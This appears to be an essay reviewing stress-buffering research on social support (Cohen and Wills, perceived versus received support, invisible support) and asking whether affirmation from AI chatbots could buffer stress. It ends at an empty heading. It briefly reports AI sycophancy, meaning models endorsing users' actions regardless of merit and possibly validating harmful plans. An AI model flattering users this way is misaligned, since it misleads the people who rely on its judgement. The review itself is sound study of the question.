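# Stress buffering and validation from AI systems: does free affirmation do what costly, reciprocal support does?

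## What the stress-buffering account of social support says

Stress buffering is a hypothesis in health psychology about why people with supportive relationships tend to be healthier than people without them. It holds that support reduces the harm stress does, so it helps people under high stress more than people under low stress. Psychologists developed it by studying support from spouses, friends, relatives and co-workers. Many people now also take their troubles to AI systems, which answer at any hour, readily affirm the user and need nothing in return. Whether such affirmation can buffer stress depends in part on how much of the original account assumes that the support comes from a person.

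Confiding in an AI system is common, though it makes up little of what people do with one. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) reports that 27% of US adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, and that about a third of those users regard the system as a friend. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had gone to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. But *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection.

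Affirming someone can mean validation, which is telling them that their feelings are understandable, or endorsement, which is telling them that their judgement or action is right. Suppose a man stays late at work and misses his sister's birthday dinner, she shouts at him, and he writes to a chatbot about it. The chatbot could validate his feelings by saying "It makes sense that her shouting hurt you" and endorse his decision by saying "You were right to stay and finish the job." A good friend might well offer the validation and withhold the endorsement. Free affirmation is either kind when it requires nothing of the giver and everyone gets it. If the sister tells the same chatbot her side, she too reads that her anger makes sense and that she was right to speak up.

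AI systems endorse people more readily than other people do. On posts to an online forum where strangers judge who was in the wrong, AI models affirmed the writer's action in 51% of the cases where human readers did not, according to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Researchers call an AI system sycophantic if it affirms users' views and actions whether or not this is warranted. For the experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues created such a system by instructing a model to agree with users and support their views.

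### Having relationships and getting something from them

Cohen and Wills (1985) set out the account in detail in *Stress, Social Support, and the Buffering Hypothesis*. They reviewed studies published through 1983 that had tested statistically whether support matters more under stress, and they wanted to explain why the results conflicted. They argued that much of the conflict arose because researchers had measured quite different things and called them all social support.

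Structural support is the number and kinds of relationships a person has, such as whether she is married, how many friends live nearby, and whether she goes to church or belongs to a club. Functional support is what those relationships provide. Studies that measured both found them only weakly correlated, at .20 to .30. Cohen and Wills explained this by pointing out that a person may get all the support she needs from one very good relationship and none from a dozen superficial ones.

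In the stress-buffering account, social support has four functions. Esteem support shows people that others value and accept them despite their faults and difficulties. Informational support is advice and other help in understanding and coping with a problem. Companionship is time spent with others in leisure and recreation, which can distract from worry or meet a need for contact. Instrumental support is money, goods and services, such as a loan or an afternoon of childcare. The four tend to come together in ordinary life, because the same friend often provides several of them, such as company at dinner and the loan of a car.

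Researchers usually measure these functions with questionnaires. The National Cancer Institute's *Social Support*, an overview of the field's measures, gives sample statements from the Interpersonal Support Evaluation List, which Cohen helped write. People rate each statement from definitely true to definitely false. The esteem scale includes "There is someone who takes pride in my accomplishments." Other statements are about having several people one trusts to help with problems, often meeting or talking with family or friends, and being able to find someone for an early ride to the airport.

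Cohen and Wills treat emotional support as another name for esteem support, but Ibrahim and colleagues measure the two separately. They define emotional support as understanding and care, and esteem support as validation and recognition of a person's strengths. In Cohen and Wills's older, wider sense, both the validation and the endorsement that the man with the angry sister received would count as esteem support, at least if he took them as signs of acceptance. Neither has to include informational support, since he could be told "you were right" and still have no better idea of why his sister shouted.

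### Where support enters the path from event to illness

According to Cohen and Wills, stress arises when people see a situation as threatening or demanding, think it important to respond, and lack an adequate response. People in this position usually feel helpless, and if they blame their own abilities for the failure to cope, they also lose self-esteem. A single event seldom does lasting damage, but problems that accumulate and persist can harm health by disturbing hormones and immune function, by leading people to drink, eat poorly and exercise too little, or by leading them to neglect self-care.

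Support can interrupt this sequence before the judgement or after it. Suppose a woman hears that her department may close. If she believes that her brother would cover the rent for a few months and that a former colleague would help her find work, she may judge the closure a nuisance rather than a disaster. The belief alone can have this effect, before either man has helped her. If she has already judged the closure a disaster and is lying awake over it, support can still help prevent illness. The colleague may solve the problem by finding her a job, or persuade her that it is less serious than she thought. Company may calm her body's stress response, and her brother may make sure she eats and sleeps.

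The definition of stress also explains why Cohen and Wills expected some functions of support to be more widely useful than others. If most stressful events bring helplessness and a threat to self-esteem, then advice that restores a sense of control and signs that others still value the person should help with most of them. Companionship and instrumental support should help only when the event creates a specific need for them. Cohen's 2004 award address, *Social Relationships and Health*, gives the example of a loan, which may help after a temporary job loss but is useless after the death of a friend. Cohen and Wills held that buffering generally requires a reasonable match between the needs a stressor creates and the support provided.

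Support might also improve health in a way that has little to do with coping. Support has a main effect if it improves well-being by the same amount at every level of stress. Cohen and Wills thought that belonging to a large network could do this by giving people regular pleasant experiences and stable roles that others recognise. Cohen adds that pressure from a network influences whether people smoke or exercise, and that feeling responsible for others gives people a reason to look after themselves. Some evidence on mortality suggested a threshold, with most of the harm falling on people who had almost no social contact and little further gain from contact above that level.

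### How to tell buffering from a main effect

A study can separate these possibilities only if it includes people at different levels of stress and people at different levels of support. The usual method is a regression, which estimates how symptoms depend on several things at once:

symptoms = a + b × stress + c × support + d × (stress × support)

If stress is scored 0 for low and 1 for high, and support 0 for absent and 1 for present, then *a* is the symptom level of unsupported people under low stress, *b* is the amount high stress adds for them, and *c* is the difference support makes under low stress. The coefficient on the last term, *d*, is the further difference support makes when stress is high. Buffering requires *d* to be negative, so that support weakens the link between stress and symptoms. In a pure main effect, *d* is zero and *c* is negative.

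Some invented symptom scores, where a higher score means more symptoms, make the contrast plain.

| | Low stress | High stress |
|---|---|---|
| Pure buffering, without support | 10 | 20 |
| Pure buffering, with support | 10 | 14 |
| Main effect only, without support | 12 | 20 |
| Main effect only, with support | 8 | 16 |

In the buffering case, support makes no difference to symptoms under low stress (10 − 10 = 0) and lowers them by 6 points under high stress (20 − 14 = 6). The difference between these differences is 6, and *d* is −6. In the main-effect case, support lowers symptoms by 4 points at both levels of stress (12 − 8 and 20 − 16), so the difference between the differences and *d* are both 0. Buffering is "pure" when, as in the buffering case above, support has no effect under low stress. Pure buffering can still be incomplete. In this example, stress raises supported people's symptoms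 from 10 to 14, whereas complete protection would have kept them at 10.

Researchers can easily mistake one pattern for the other. If they ignore stress and compare equal numbers of people with and without support, the averages are 12 and 15 in the buffering case and 12 and 16 in the main-effect case. Support looks generally beneficial both times, though in the buffering case it did nothing for the half under low stress. For this reason, Cohen and Wills would not count an average benefit as evidence for the main-effect model when a study had also found an interaction, unless supported people were better off under low stress as well. Researchers who recruit only distressed people would find a gap of 6 points or 4, but could not tell from either figure what support would have done for the same people under low stress. The table also does not show whether mood improves right after a comforting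 conversation. Someone may feel better that evening and still develop just as many symptoms over the following weeks.

Buffering is also hard to detect even when it exists, because the analysis divides its effect between the terms for the average effects of stress and support and the term for their product. Large samples and reliable measures make it easier to detect, so Cohen and Wills gave little weight to studies that measured support with a single question or reduced graded scores to "high" and "low", which discards information. They also required that stress predict symptoms in the sample, since support cannot reduce an effect that stress does not have.

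A subtler worry was that measures of stress and support overlapped. Most studies measured stress with a checklist of recent life events, including divorce and bereavement. A new widow scores high on stress and low on support because of the same loss. Enough people like her in the high-stress, low-support group would raise its symptoms and produce what looks like buffering. Cohen and Wills found the opposite pattern in the studies they reviewed. Those in which stress and support scores were uncorrelated all showed clear buffering, while three with obvious overlap did not.

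### What the studies showed

The most consistent evidence came from studies of confidants. Thirteen studies measured, in various ways, whether people had someone to confide in, and in ten of them having a confidant weakened the link between stress and symptoms. Cohen and Wills attributed the other three results to poor measures or unsuitable samples. These explanations deserve somewhat less weight because they came after the fact, but ten out of thirteen is a good record even without them.

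These studies covered varied stressors. One team compared people living near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant with people living elsewhere, and found that confiding relationships buffered psychological symptoms but not physiological measures of stress. Another team followed people whose jobs had been disrupted. Having a confidant reduced the harm to their self-esteem and sense of mastery, and after accounting for those two factors, the team found no separate buffering of depression. That fits the idea that confidants help by countering helplessness and shame.

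Cohen and Wills concluded that a single confidant is enough for buffering and that a wide range of social contacts is not. Two decades later, Cohen still wrote that the critical factor is the perception that others, "even one reliable source", will provide appropriate aid. But in two of the studies Cohen and Wills reviewed, the protection depended on who the confidant was. Among women who had been through severe life events, and among women who had recently given birth, a confiding husband or boyfriend was protective and other confidants were not. Cohen and Wills suggested that such intimate ties may be better at providing esteem and information, or that something else about living as a couple protects them. The finding that one confidant can be enough may therefore not apply to a person whose one dependable listener is a chatbot.

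Fewer studies measured each function separately. The best of them, by Cohen and a colleague, used the Interpersonal Support Evaluation List with college students. Esteem and informational support each buffered depressive symptoms independently of the other scales. Companionship also buffered them, but not independently, and instrumental support did not buffer them. Instrumental support could buffer when it fitted the situation. In the study of new mothers, those whose husbands helped with housework, shopping and the older children had fewer depressive symptoms under stress. In a study of male executives, whose stress came largely from work, support from the boss buffered that stress. Family support helped only the executives with a hardy personality and was associated with more symptoms in the others.

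Measures of social networks gave a different result. When researchers combined many questions about neighbours, relatives, friends and community organisations into one index, people with higher scores usually had fewer symptoms, and the advantage was about as large under low stress as under high stress. Simple counts, such as the number of friends nearby, often predicted nothing. Marriage is also a structural measure, but several studies found that it buffered stress. Cohen and Wills explained this by arguing that a lasting, intimate relationship usually supplies several functions at once, which is reasonable but blurs the line between structure and function.

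The separation also appears in a study of mortality that Cohen describes. Among healthy Swedish men aged 50 and over, those who had many stressful events in the previous year were much more likely to die during the next seven years. The extra risk was smaller among men who believed they had plenty of emotional support available. That belief made no difference among men with few stressful events, which is the pure buffering pattern. Social integration, meaning participation in a broad range of relationships, did not buffer the risk.

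All the successful measures of functional support assessed perceived support, a person's belief that adequate help would be available if needed. When researchers measured received support, the help that others had actually given, they found no buffering. For the main measure of received support, people marked how often each of 40 supportive acts had happened to them in the past month. Those who reported more support also reported more stressful events, and in one study more symptoms. Cohen and his colleague used both kinds of measure in the study of college students and found buffering with perceived support but not with the list of received acts.

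Cohen and Wills argued that lists of received help reflect both how much support a person has available and how badly the person has recently needed it. Someone in a crisis asks for and gets more help, so help and distress rise together even if the help is doing good. They therefore did not conclude that receiving help is useless. Surveys of AI use have the same weakness. In the study that Gawel reports, almost half of generative AI users with severe psychological distress turned to it for help, compared with nearly a third of users overall. Because distress leads people to seek support, this pattern would appear whether AI support helped or harmed them.

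### Why belief should matter, and why it has to be belief in adequate help

Cohen and Wills had reason to expect perceived support to matter. If support works partly by changing how people interpret an event and what they think they can do about it, its effect depends on what they believe at the time. A woman who doesn't know that her brother would gladly pay her rent will be as frightened as a woman with no brother. Perceived support continued to buffer stress in studies of chronic strain, although belief might be expected to matter less when troubles go on for years, because people eventually have to ask for the help and see whether it comes.

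But they left room for a second explanation. Perceived support may have done well in those studies because it is a good indirect measure of the effective help people are getting. Which explanation is right matters little for a person with good friends, but it matters for a person with a chatbot. If the belief itself protects people, then knowing that an attentive reply is available at any hour could make a bad day less threatening, even when the person doesn't use the chatbot. If the belief is mostly a sign of years of good help from other people, a new belief about a machine might bring none of that benefit.

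Adequacy became part of the account after Australian researchers asked people separately whether they had supportive relationships and whether they found them adequate. Perceived adequacy was the better buffer against stress. Cohen and Wills thought that other researchers had been measuring it without noticing, since people asked whether they have someone to turn to will naturally think of someone worth turning to. Their view of stress also implies that adequacy matters, because help that a person expects to be useless cannot make an event look more manageable. A chatbot's constant availability is therefore not enough to buffer stress. Its users must also believe that it will be useful when things go wrong, and they may have reason to doubt this if it agrees with everyone.

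### The limits of the evidence, and what they mean for a machine

Nearly all the evidence in the review is correlational. Some studies followed people over time and controlled for their earlier symptoms, which makes it unlikely that the results arose merely because unhappy people lose their friends. But Cohen and Wills wrote that only true experiments, with people randomly assigned to receive support or not, would permit definite causal conclusions. They expected such experiments to be difficult because researchers would have to change what people believe about the help available to them, which is hard even in a laboratory.

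They considered personality the most serious rival explanation. Socially competent people may be good at both making supportive friends and handling trouble, so an apparent benefit of support could actually be an effect of competence. According to the National Cancer Institute overview, later measurements show that when people rate each of their supporters separately, about 15% of the variation in the ratings reflects the rater's personality and about 55% reflects the actual relationships. Personality accounts for a larger share when people rate their whole network at once, as most questionnaires ask them to do.

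People don't need charm or social skill to get an attentive answer from an AI system, and researchers can assign access to one at random. This makes the experiment that Cohen and Wills wanted easier to run with an AI system than with a friend. But assigning access at random does not guarantee that people's belief in the support will be random too. A trusting person may come to rely on the system within a day while a sceptical one never does, and a study that then compared those who rely on it with those who don't would again confuse the effects of support with those of personality.

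There was little evidence that support has to match the stressor, as Cohen and Wills said themselves. Roughly nine in ten of the studies combined many kinds of life events into a single score, so nobody could tell which kind of support had met which kind of need. The results were equally compatible with the simpler idea that esteem and informational support do all the buffering, whatever the stressor. If that is right, an endless supply of free affirmation might help a lot, but if matching is necessary, it would do little for someone with unpaid bills. The 1985 review can't settle the question, though later researchers tested matching more directly.

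Cohen and Wills also deliberately excluded professional helpers and considered only support from family, friends, co-workers and similar people. In some respects an AI system resembles the excluded helpers, such as counsellors and helpline volunteers. It is open to strangers, has no life in common with them and expects no help back. The review provides no evidence on whether professional support buffers stress. Applying its conclusions to AI therefore means generalizing from informal to professional support, and then, less safely, from people to machines.

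Cohen and Wills also noted in their review that receiving support can have drawbacks, especially when people have had to ask for it or feel indebted afterwards. They thought that most effective support probably passes between people in daily life, without anyone asking for it or quite noticing it, and that questionnaires on perceived support may be measuring whether people have others around for this informal give-and-take. A chatbot user incurs no debt, but usually still has to start the conversation and explain the problem. There is also little give-and-take, because the chatbot needs nothing from the user.

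The definitions of esteem support and perceived support don't exclude machines. Esteem support depends on what a person learns about being valued, and perceived support is a belief about available help, so a chatbot could in principle provide the first and be the object of the second. But the questionnaire items refer to "someone" and "people", and the respondents whose scores produced the buffering findings had only human beings in mind. To extend the account to AI systems, researchers would need to measure separately how far people believe that adequate help is available from an AI system. They could then enter that belief into the regression alongside support from other people and test whether it weakens the link between stress and later symptoms. A negative product term for stress and perceived AI support, with human support held constant, would be evidence of buffering. If the term were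 zero and users were better off by the same amount at every level of stress, the benefit would be a main effect.

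## Support people expect and support they receive

People who believe they could get help if they needed it tend to be better off than people who don't. But people who have recently received a lot of help often feel no better than others, and sometimes feel worse. In 1985, Cohen and Wills found buffering for perceived support but not for received support. This is surprising because you would expect people to believe in help mainly because they have had it. The difference matters for AI systems because a comforting message from a chatbot is received support, and most of the good evidence is about perceived support.

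### How closely belief follows help

*The relationship between self-reported received and perceived social support* (Haber et al., 2007) combined 23 studies that had measured both kinds of support. All the studies measured received support with the list of 40 supportive acts that Cohen and Wills had discussed. The average correlation between received and perceived support was .32, or .35 after correcting for the unreliability of the questionnaires.

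Squaring the correlation of .35 shows that the amount of help people received last month accounts for about 12% of the variance in their perceived support. Haber and colleagues put the shared variance at 10 to 15%. These figures may be too high, because the same people filled in both questionnaires and a person's general outlook can affect both sets of answers.

Correlations in individual studies ranged from .01 to .64. The correlation was .45 in studies that used the Interpersonal Support Evaluation List, which asks about several kinds of help, and .28 in studies that asked people how satisfied they were with their support. Poor memory probably doesn't explain the weak link, because in a study that Haber and colleagues cite, givers and receivers agreed well about which supportive acts had taken place, with a correlation of .75.

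Timing probably explains some of the gap. The list covers about a month, while people form beliefs about friends and relatives over years. A woman with three devoted sisters and an uneventful month will accurately score high on perceived support and low on received support.

### Which of the two predicts well-being

Researchers long believed that perceived support was a better predictor than received support, though they had little firm evidence. In the 1980s, Wethington and Kessler's *Perceived Support, Received Support, and Adjustment to Stressful Life Events* reanalysed limited data and found only provisional evidence for the idea. Haber and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that two earlier meta-analyses had failed to confirm it. Neither was a strong test, because one was not designed to compare the two kinds of support and the other only counted how many studies found an effect.

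*Social support and psychological adjustment* (2024), a much larger comparison, combines 60 meta-analyses covering more than 2,700 studies and 2.1 million people. Across all kinds of support, the average correlation with good adjustment was .24, and it was stronger for perceived than for received support. Some of that correlation reflects other differences between people, since it fell to .17 in the six meta-analyses that controlled for them. It was also weaker in studies that followed people over time than in studies that questioned them once.

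Yeo, Lansford and Rudolph examined perceived support in *How does perceived social support relate to human thriving?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 604 studies. DUPRI, a research institute at Duke University, gives the average correlations in its summary, *How Social Support Fuels Human Thriving*: .35 with mental health, .37 with work performance, .24 with physical health and .21 with educational functioning. The 95% interval for mental health runs from .15 to .58, so the size of that link is quite uncertain. Support from parents, peers and teachers had similar links to mental health, as did emotional, informational and practical support. Because the meta-analysis left out received support, it can't show which kind predicts these outcomes better.

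Averages like these can't separate buffering from a main effect, and later findings on buffering are less encouraging than the 1985 review. Shorey and Lakey (2011) write in *Perceived and Capitalization Support Are Substantially Similar* that main effects of perceived support appear consistently, but buffering effects are often difficult to replicate.

### Help that goes unnoticed

The best-known evidence that noticed help can backfire comes from couples in which one partner was preparing for a bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) asked both partners to keep daily diaries. The examinee recorded whether the partner had given emotional support that day, and the partner separately recorded whether he or she had given any. Shrout, Bolger and colleagues, in *The Effects of Daily Support Transactions During Acute Stress*, set out the statistical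 model behind this work. Leaving out the terms for things like weekends and the approach of the exam, it is:

tomorrow's mood = a + b × today's mood + c × support the examinee reports + d × support the partner reports

Each support term is 1 on a day with support and 0 on a day without. If both partners report support, the model predicts a change in mood of *c* + *d*. If only the partner reports it, the predicted change is *d* alone. Researchers call this kind of support invisible, because the examinee may not have noticed it or thought of it as help. For example, a husband might quietly take over the school run, or talk about his own exam nerves without mentioning his wife's. He might then report giving support while she reports receiving none.

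In the 2000 study, examinees who noticed emotional support were more anxious and depressed the next day. Examinees whose partners reported giving support were less depressed the next day, after adjusting for the examinees' own reports. Examinees seemed to do best when they received support but didn't notice it.

Diaries can't show that noticing the help caused the bad mood, so Bolger and Amarel (2007) ran experiments. In three studies with a total of 257 participants, they told undergraduates to prepare an impromptu speech that others would evaluate. A student secretly working for the researchers then gave some of them practical advice (in two studies) or reassurance (in the third). The researchers randomly varied whether this support was visible, meaning openly given, or invisible, meaning in a form that participants would not take as help. To give visible advice, the peer might say "You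 should start with a summary"; to give it invisibly, she might remark that she always starts with one. Students who got visible support became more distressed than those who got invisible support or none.

According to Medical Xpress (2010), an observational study of 85 couples also linked better mood to invisible rather than visible support. Howland and Simpson filmed people talking to their partners about something they wanted to change in themselves, and trained observers coded how visible the partners' support was.

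But the diary finding did not hold up when Bolger's own group repeated the study with more than three times as many couples. Shrout and colleagues analysed diaries from 312 examinees, who reported their moods every morning and evening during the five weeks before the exam. Emotional support that examinees noticed was associated with more vigour the next evening and less anger the same evening. Its only apparent drawback was a slight, statistically doubtful rise in anxiety. Support that partners reported giving was associated with worse moods the next morning, when examinees scored 0.12 points higher on depressed mood and 0.16 points higher on fatigue, on scales from 0 to 4. After checking the data in many ways, the researchers concluded that the model was not the problem and wrote that they had to "back off from this simple take home message" about invisible support.

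This problem affects the experiments less than the diary studies, because random assignment rules out most rival explanations. The experiments show that visible help can make a nervous person more nervous, at least for a few minutes and when it comes from a stranger. But they don't establish that unnoticed help is generally better in a marriage, and the larger diary study gives some reason to doubt that it is.

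### Whether trouble brings the help

Cohen and Wills had already suspected that received support looks bad because people in trouble get more of it. The invented figures below show how badly this can mislead. Dana has just lost her job, and Ruth has had a quiet month. Each has a brother and a neighbour who sometimes help.

| | Helpful acts this month | Distress when with this person (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
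| Dana and her brother | 8 | 6 |
| Dana and her neighbour | 4 | 8 |
| Ruth and her brother | 3 | 2 |
| Ruth and her neighbour | 1 | 4 |

Dana is less distressed with the person who helps her more, and so is Ruth. But a researcher who compared the two women would conclude that more help is associated with more distress, because Dana gets an average of 6 acts of help from each person and has an average distress score of 7, while Ruth gets 2 and scores 3.

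Lakey and his team found this reversal in real data. As Shorey and Lakey describe it, people who typically receive a lot of support also typically have more negative feelings, but any one person has fewer negative feelings around whoever gives them the most support. This explains much of why received support has done so badly in surveys. It doesn't explain why perceived support does well, because received support could not account for the link between perceived support and good mood, even after the team separated the two patterns.

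The diary studies partly guard against the same error. Bolger and his colleagues held today's mood constant when they predicted tomorrow's, and in later computer simulations this was enough to avoid mistaking distress that attracts support for distress that support causes. An outside event that causes both was a more serious threat, though judging from the simulations, it was unlikely to produce effects as large as those in the original study. Such an event may still explain some of the later, opposite result. For example, a wife who sees her husband panic over a practice test at four o'clock may comfort him at five, and both the panic and the comfort will then predict a bad evening.

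Research on mortality poses a similar problem. Uchino (2009), in *Understanding the Links Between Social Support and Physical Health*, reviewed studies in which people who perceived more support were less likely to die during the follow-up period. In many of the studies of received practical help, people who got more help were more likely to die. This may be because frail people need more help. Uchino points out that most of these studies had taken people's initial health or disability into account, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out. For example, a daughter may start doing her father's shopping because she has noticed a decline that no health questionnaire has picked up.

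### What visible help can imply

In the speech experiments, Bolger and Amarel also found considerable evidence that visible support made students feel less capable. They tested whether students felt worse because they compared themselves with a more competent helper, and found no evidence for this. Between people who live together, visible help may have other drawbacks, such as making the recipient feel indebted or less independent.

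If visible help does harm because of what it implies, then visible help with a better message should do no harm. Maisel and Gable (2009) tested a version of this idea in *The Paradox of Received Social Support*. They had 67 couples who lived together fill in questionnaires every night for two weeks. On days when people had told their partner about a bad event outside the relationship, they rated how responsive the partner had been, meaning how far they felt understood, valued and cared for. The partners rated how responsive they had tried to be.

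Maisel and Gable's initial results resembled those of the original diary study. Compared with days when nobody had shared a problem, sadness was 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale when both partners reported support, and only 0.06 points higher when just the giver did. They then divided the days by how responsive the receiver found the support. When only the receiver reported support and found it unresponsive, sadness was 0.28 points higher and felt connection to the partner was 0.48 points lower. When the receiver found it responsive, sadness hardly changed and connection was 0.17 points higher than on days when nobody had shared a problem. Anxiety was still somewhat higher even with responsive support.

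Some of this link could run from mood to ratings, since a sad person may judge the same reply to be cold. Maisel and Gable found that one day's mood did not predict the next day's ratings of responsiveness, but that can't rule out an influence within the same evening. The days when only the giver reported support are more persuasive, because the giver rated responsiveness and the receiver rated mood. On those days, sadness was 0.14 points higher after unresponsive support and unchanged after responsive support. So invisible help could also be harmful if the partner had made little effort to understand.

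Feeling understood may not matter most, however. *Regulatory Effectiveness of Social Support* reports eight studies of support that addresses what people need to manage themselves and their situation. How well support met these needs predicted self-management outcomes better than responsiveness did. People who received more of this kind of support were more motivated to do well on a stressful speech, and the more motivated speakers performed better.

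Invisible help also gives people no reason to expect more help later, because they never noticed it, and studies of next-day mood would miss this disadvantage. In *When Visibility Matters*, researchers filmed 61 couples discussing one partner's personal goal and found that visible emotional support could leave that partner feeling more supported. A husband who always helps in secret may spare his wife some embarrassment but leave her less sure that she can rely on him later.

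### The perceiver and the relationship

Received help explains so little of perceived support that the rest may depend partly on the person perceiving it. Uchino argues that perceived support begins in childhood, with affectionate and dependable parents, and develops along with self-esteem, social skills and a sense of control. It tends to stay stable even when people's circumstances change. In one study he cites, medical students who felt closer to their parents had more people they could turn to 30 years later.

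Shorey and Lakey estimate that about a quarter of the variation in perceived support comes from a stable tendency to see other people as supportive. The National Cancer Institute overview gives a lower figure for ratings of individual supporters. People with this tendency rate a person as more supportive than others do, even when everyone has read the same information about that person. The tendency could inflate the link between perceived support and mental health, since a cheerful outlook may improve both scores. But it can't easily explain the links with physical measures, and Uchino cites several studies in which personality did not account for them.

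Relational regulation theory, which Lakey and Orehek proposed in 2011, holds that the particular relationship matters more than either person's general character. They wanted to explain the main effect of perceived support, which they thought the stress-buffering account handled badly. In their view, people keep their moods, thoughts and actions steady through ordinary conversation and shared activities, and seldom by discussing how to cope with stress. Which people and activities help depends largely on personal taste. For example, a man might feel better after an hour of arguing about football with his brother-in-law, while his wife might prefer to do something else.

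The theory defines "relationship" numerically, using a method described in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*. Suppose that people rate one another's supportiveness from 0 to 10 and the average rating is 5. Dana rates everyone 1 point higher than most people do, and others rate her brother half a point below average, so we would expect her to rate him 5 + 1 − 0.5 = 5.5. If she rates him 8, the extra 2.5 points come from their relationship, because the 5.5 already accounts for her general optimism and his general helpfulness.

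Studies have supported some of the theory's predictions. If perceived support comes from ordinary interaction, it should be closely related to how people respond to one another's good news. Shorey and Lakey asked 356 students to rate their mother, father and closest friend or partner on both, and the two sets of ratings were substantially related. *Key Perceived Support Effects Emerge in Brief Conversations Among Strangers* (Hesse, Lakey and colleagues, 2017) reports a replication in which links between perceived support and mood appeared after strangers had talked for ten minutes, with little time to discuss stress or coping. Such links evidently do not require a long history of effective help.

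The supporter need not even know that the other person exists. In *Symbolic Providers Help People Regulate Affect Relationally*, Lakey, Cooper and colleagues (2014) asked people to rate the supportiveness of figures they knew only through the media. These ratings were linked to mood in the same way as ratings of people they knew personally. After the researchers worsened participants' moods, watching such figures helped them recover. These findings concern mood over a short period, so they provide little evidence about whether such figures protect people from the effects of losing a job.

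Taste can't be the full explanation either. *One-size-fits-all or friend-specific?* (2026) studied 328 people in 87 groups of close friends and found that support depended both on the particular friendship and on people's general tendencies, with some people giving more support to everyone.

These findings suggest that perceived support predicts well-being better than received support for several reasons. People tend to receive more support when they are in need or distressed, which makes that support look less helpful than it is, and some visible help makes people feel incapable or misunderstood. Perceived support scores reflect a hopeful outlook and years of enjoyable company as well as the belief that help would come. That belief is the part Cohen and Wills thought could make a threatening event look manageable, and nobody has shown how much of perceived support's advantage is due to it.

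### Where support from an AI system belongs

A single affirming reply from a chatbot is received support. When the man who missed his sister's birthday dinner reads that his hurt feelings make sense, he receives a supportive message at a particular moment, which a researcher could count. An experiment that gives people one such message and then measures their mood therefore tests received support.

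The reply is about as visible as support can be, since he asked for it and can see the answer on his screen. But it may not affect him as visible advice affected the students in the speech experiments, who had not chosen to receive advice and could take it as a sign that a peer doubted them. He chose to ask, and a system that comforts everyone gives him little reason to think it has singled him out as either incompetent or worthwhile. If Maisel and Gable's results carry over to machines, the reply's effect will depend largely on whether he feels understood, valued and cared for.

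Standing access to a chatbot is different, because the man may go into a difficult meeting with his boss believing that, if it goes badly, he can talk it over with the chatbot that night and will then know what to do. That belief is perceived support. If he thinks only that the chatbot will be there and will take his side, he believes that it is available but not that it is adequate. To measure perceived support from AI, researchers therefore can't rely on a statement like "I can talk to it whenever I want", because almost any user could truthfully agree with it. They would have to ask what users expect the chatbot to do for them if they lost their job or their marriage broke down.

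Researchers also cannot infer the belief from the number of supportive messages a person has read, since received and perceived support are only loosely related even among people. Haber and colleagues cite one rigorous study in which deliberately increasing supportive behaviour raised perceived support and three in which it did not. According to the National Cancer Institute overview, one reason is that people usually judge how supportive someone is from an overall impression and rarely go back over particular acts. A user who has read two hundred kind replies may have formed the impression that the chatbot understands her, or that it would say the same to anybody.

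Relational regulation theory allows for a benefit without any such belief. Chatting with an AI system about gardening every evening may improve someone's mood, as watching a favourite presenter does for other people. If so, the benefit would probably be a main effect. It would also vary with taste, so affirmation in one standard style would suit some users and irritate others.

A person can also be wrong to expect that the chatbot will help her. If that expectation makes losing her job less frightening, it may spare her weeks of worry, even though the chatbot would be little use if she did lose it. After that, she depends on the help she actually receives. If she had counted on the chatbot instead of telling her brother she was worried, he may have made no plans to help with the rent.

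## The case that support from an AI system can buffer stress

Someone who thinks that an AI system can buffer stress might argue from the conclusions of Cohen and Wills like this:

1. Support buffers stress if people believe that adequate help will be available when they need it.
2. Most stressful events make people feel helpless or threaten their self-esteem, so esteem support and informational support help with most of them.
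3. One confidant who provides both is enough.
4. An AI system provides both at any hour, doesn't tire of doing so, and leaves its user with no favour to return.
5. People who use the system notice this and come to believe that adequate help is available.

If all of this is true, stress should do less harm to people who rely on an AI system than to similar people who have nobody to rely on. The argument also assumes that believing in a machine's help has the same effect as believing in a person's.

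The case for AI support is most persuasive for people without a confidant. If one confidant is enough, a second adds little, but a first could make a large difference. Cohen and Wills counted having a confidant as functional support because it implies that esteem support, and probably information, is available. On this reasoning, confidants protect people through the support they provide, so an AI system that provided the same support should also protect them.

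An AI system's constant availability may also matter. One questionnaire in the 1985 review included a question about whether people had anyone they would be willing to wake in the middle of the night to talk about a serious problem. A man may have several friends who would gladly answer and still be unwilling to wake any of them. If he would readily open a chatbot, he can get help at an hour when he wouldn't ask a friend.

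The argument also does not require the AI system to care about anyone. Suppose the woman whose department may close expects a chatbot to calm her down, explain her severance terms and help her rewrite her CV. That expectation may be enough to make the closure less frightening, even if she thinks the chatbot has no feelings.

### Empathy that does not run out

In early 2024, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues argued in *In praise of empathic AI* that AI systems could improve people's lives by expressing empathy. They focused on how an AI system's words affect the people who read them, leaving aside whether a machine can really have empathy. They thought those words could make people feel understood and cared for, even people who regard the empathy as simulated, much as television viewers become absorbed in the lives of fictional characters.

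Inzlicht and colleagues base much of their case on the limits of human empathy. People find empathising tiring and come to avoid it, and they empathise more readily with their own group than with outsiders. When Inzlicht and colleagues tried out ChatGPT, it expressed empathy consistently over time and equally for different groups. These tests were informal, but few people would dispute that a chatbot doesn't get tired.

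It is less certain whether an AI system's empathy is good enough. Inzlicht and colleagues cited a study in which health professionals compared ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to patients' questions on an internet forum. The professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers for both quality and bedside manner. But they were rating answers to other people's questions, and Inzlicht and colleagues pointed out that researchers still needed to ask the recipients whether they felt cared for.

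Inzlicht and colleagues also acknowledged drawbacks. They thought it dishonest to give people machine empathy without disclosing its source, and they worried about privacy, carers losing their jobs, and companies manipulating users who had grown attached. Some of their other concerns bear directly on buffering. People may feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make an effort specifically for them, in which case an AI system provides less esteem support than its words suggest. People who get used to endless empathy may be disappointed by their friends' limited sympathy, and people who leave comforting to AI may get worse at it themselves. Either change could leave users with less human support. Unconditional empathy might also validate a harmful plan, such as exploiting a partner, which would make it poor informational support. They considered the long-term effects unknown but thought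 the chance to relieve suffering justified serious research.

### Less fear of being judged

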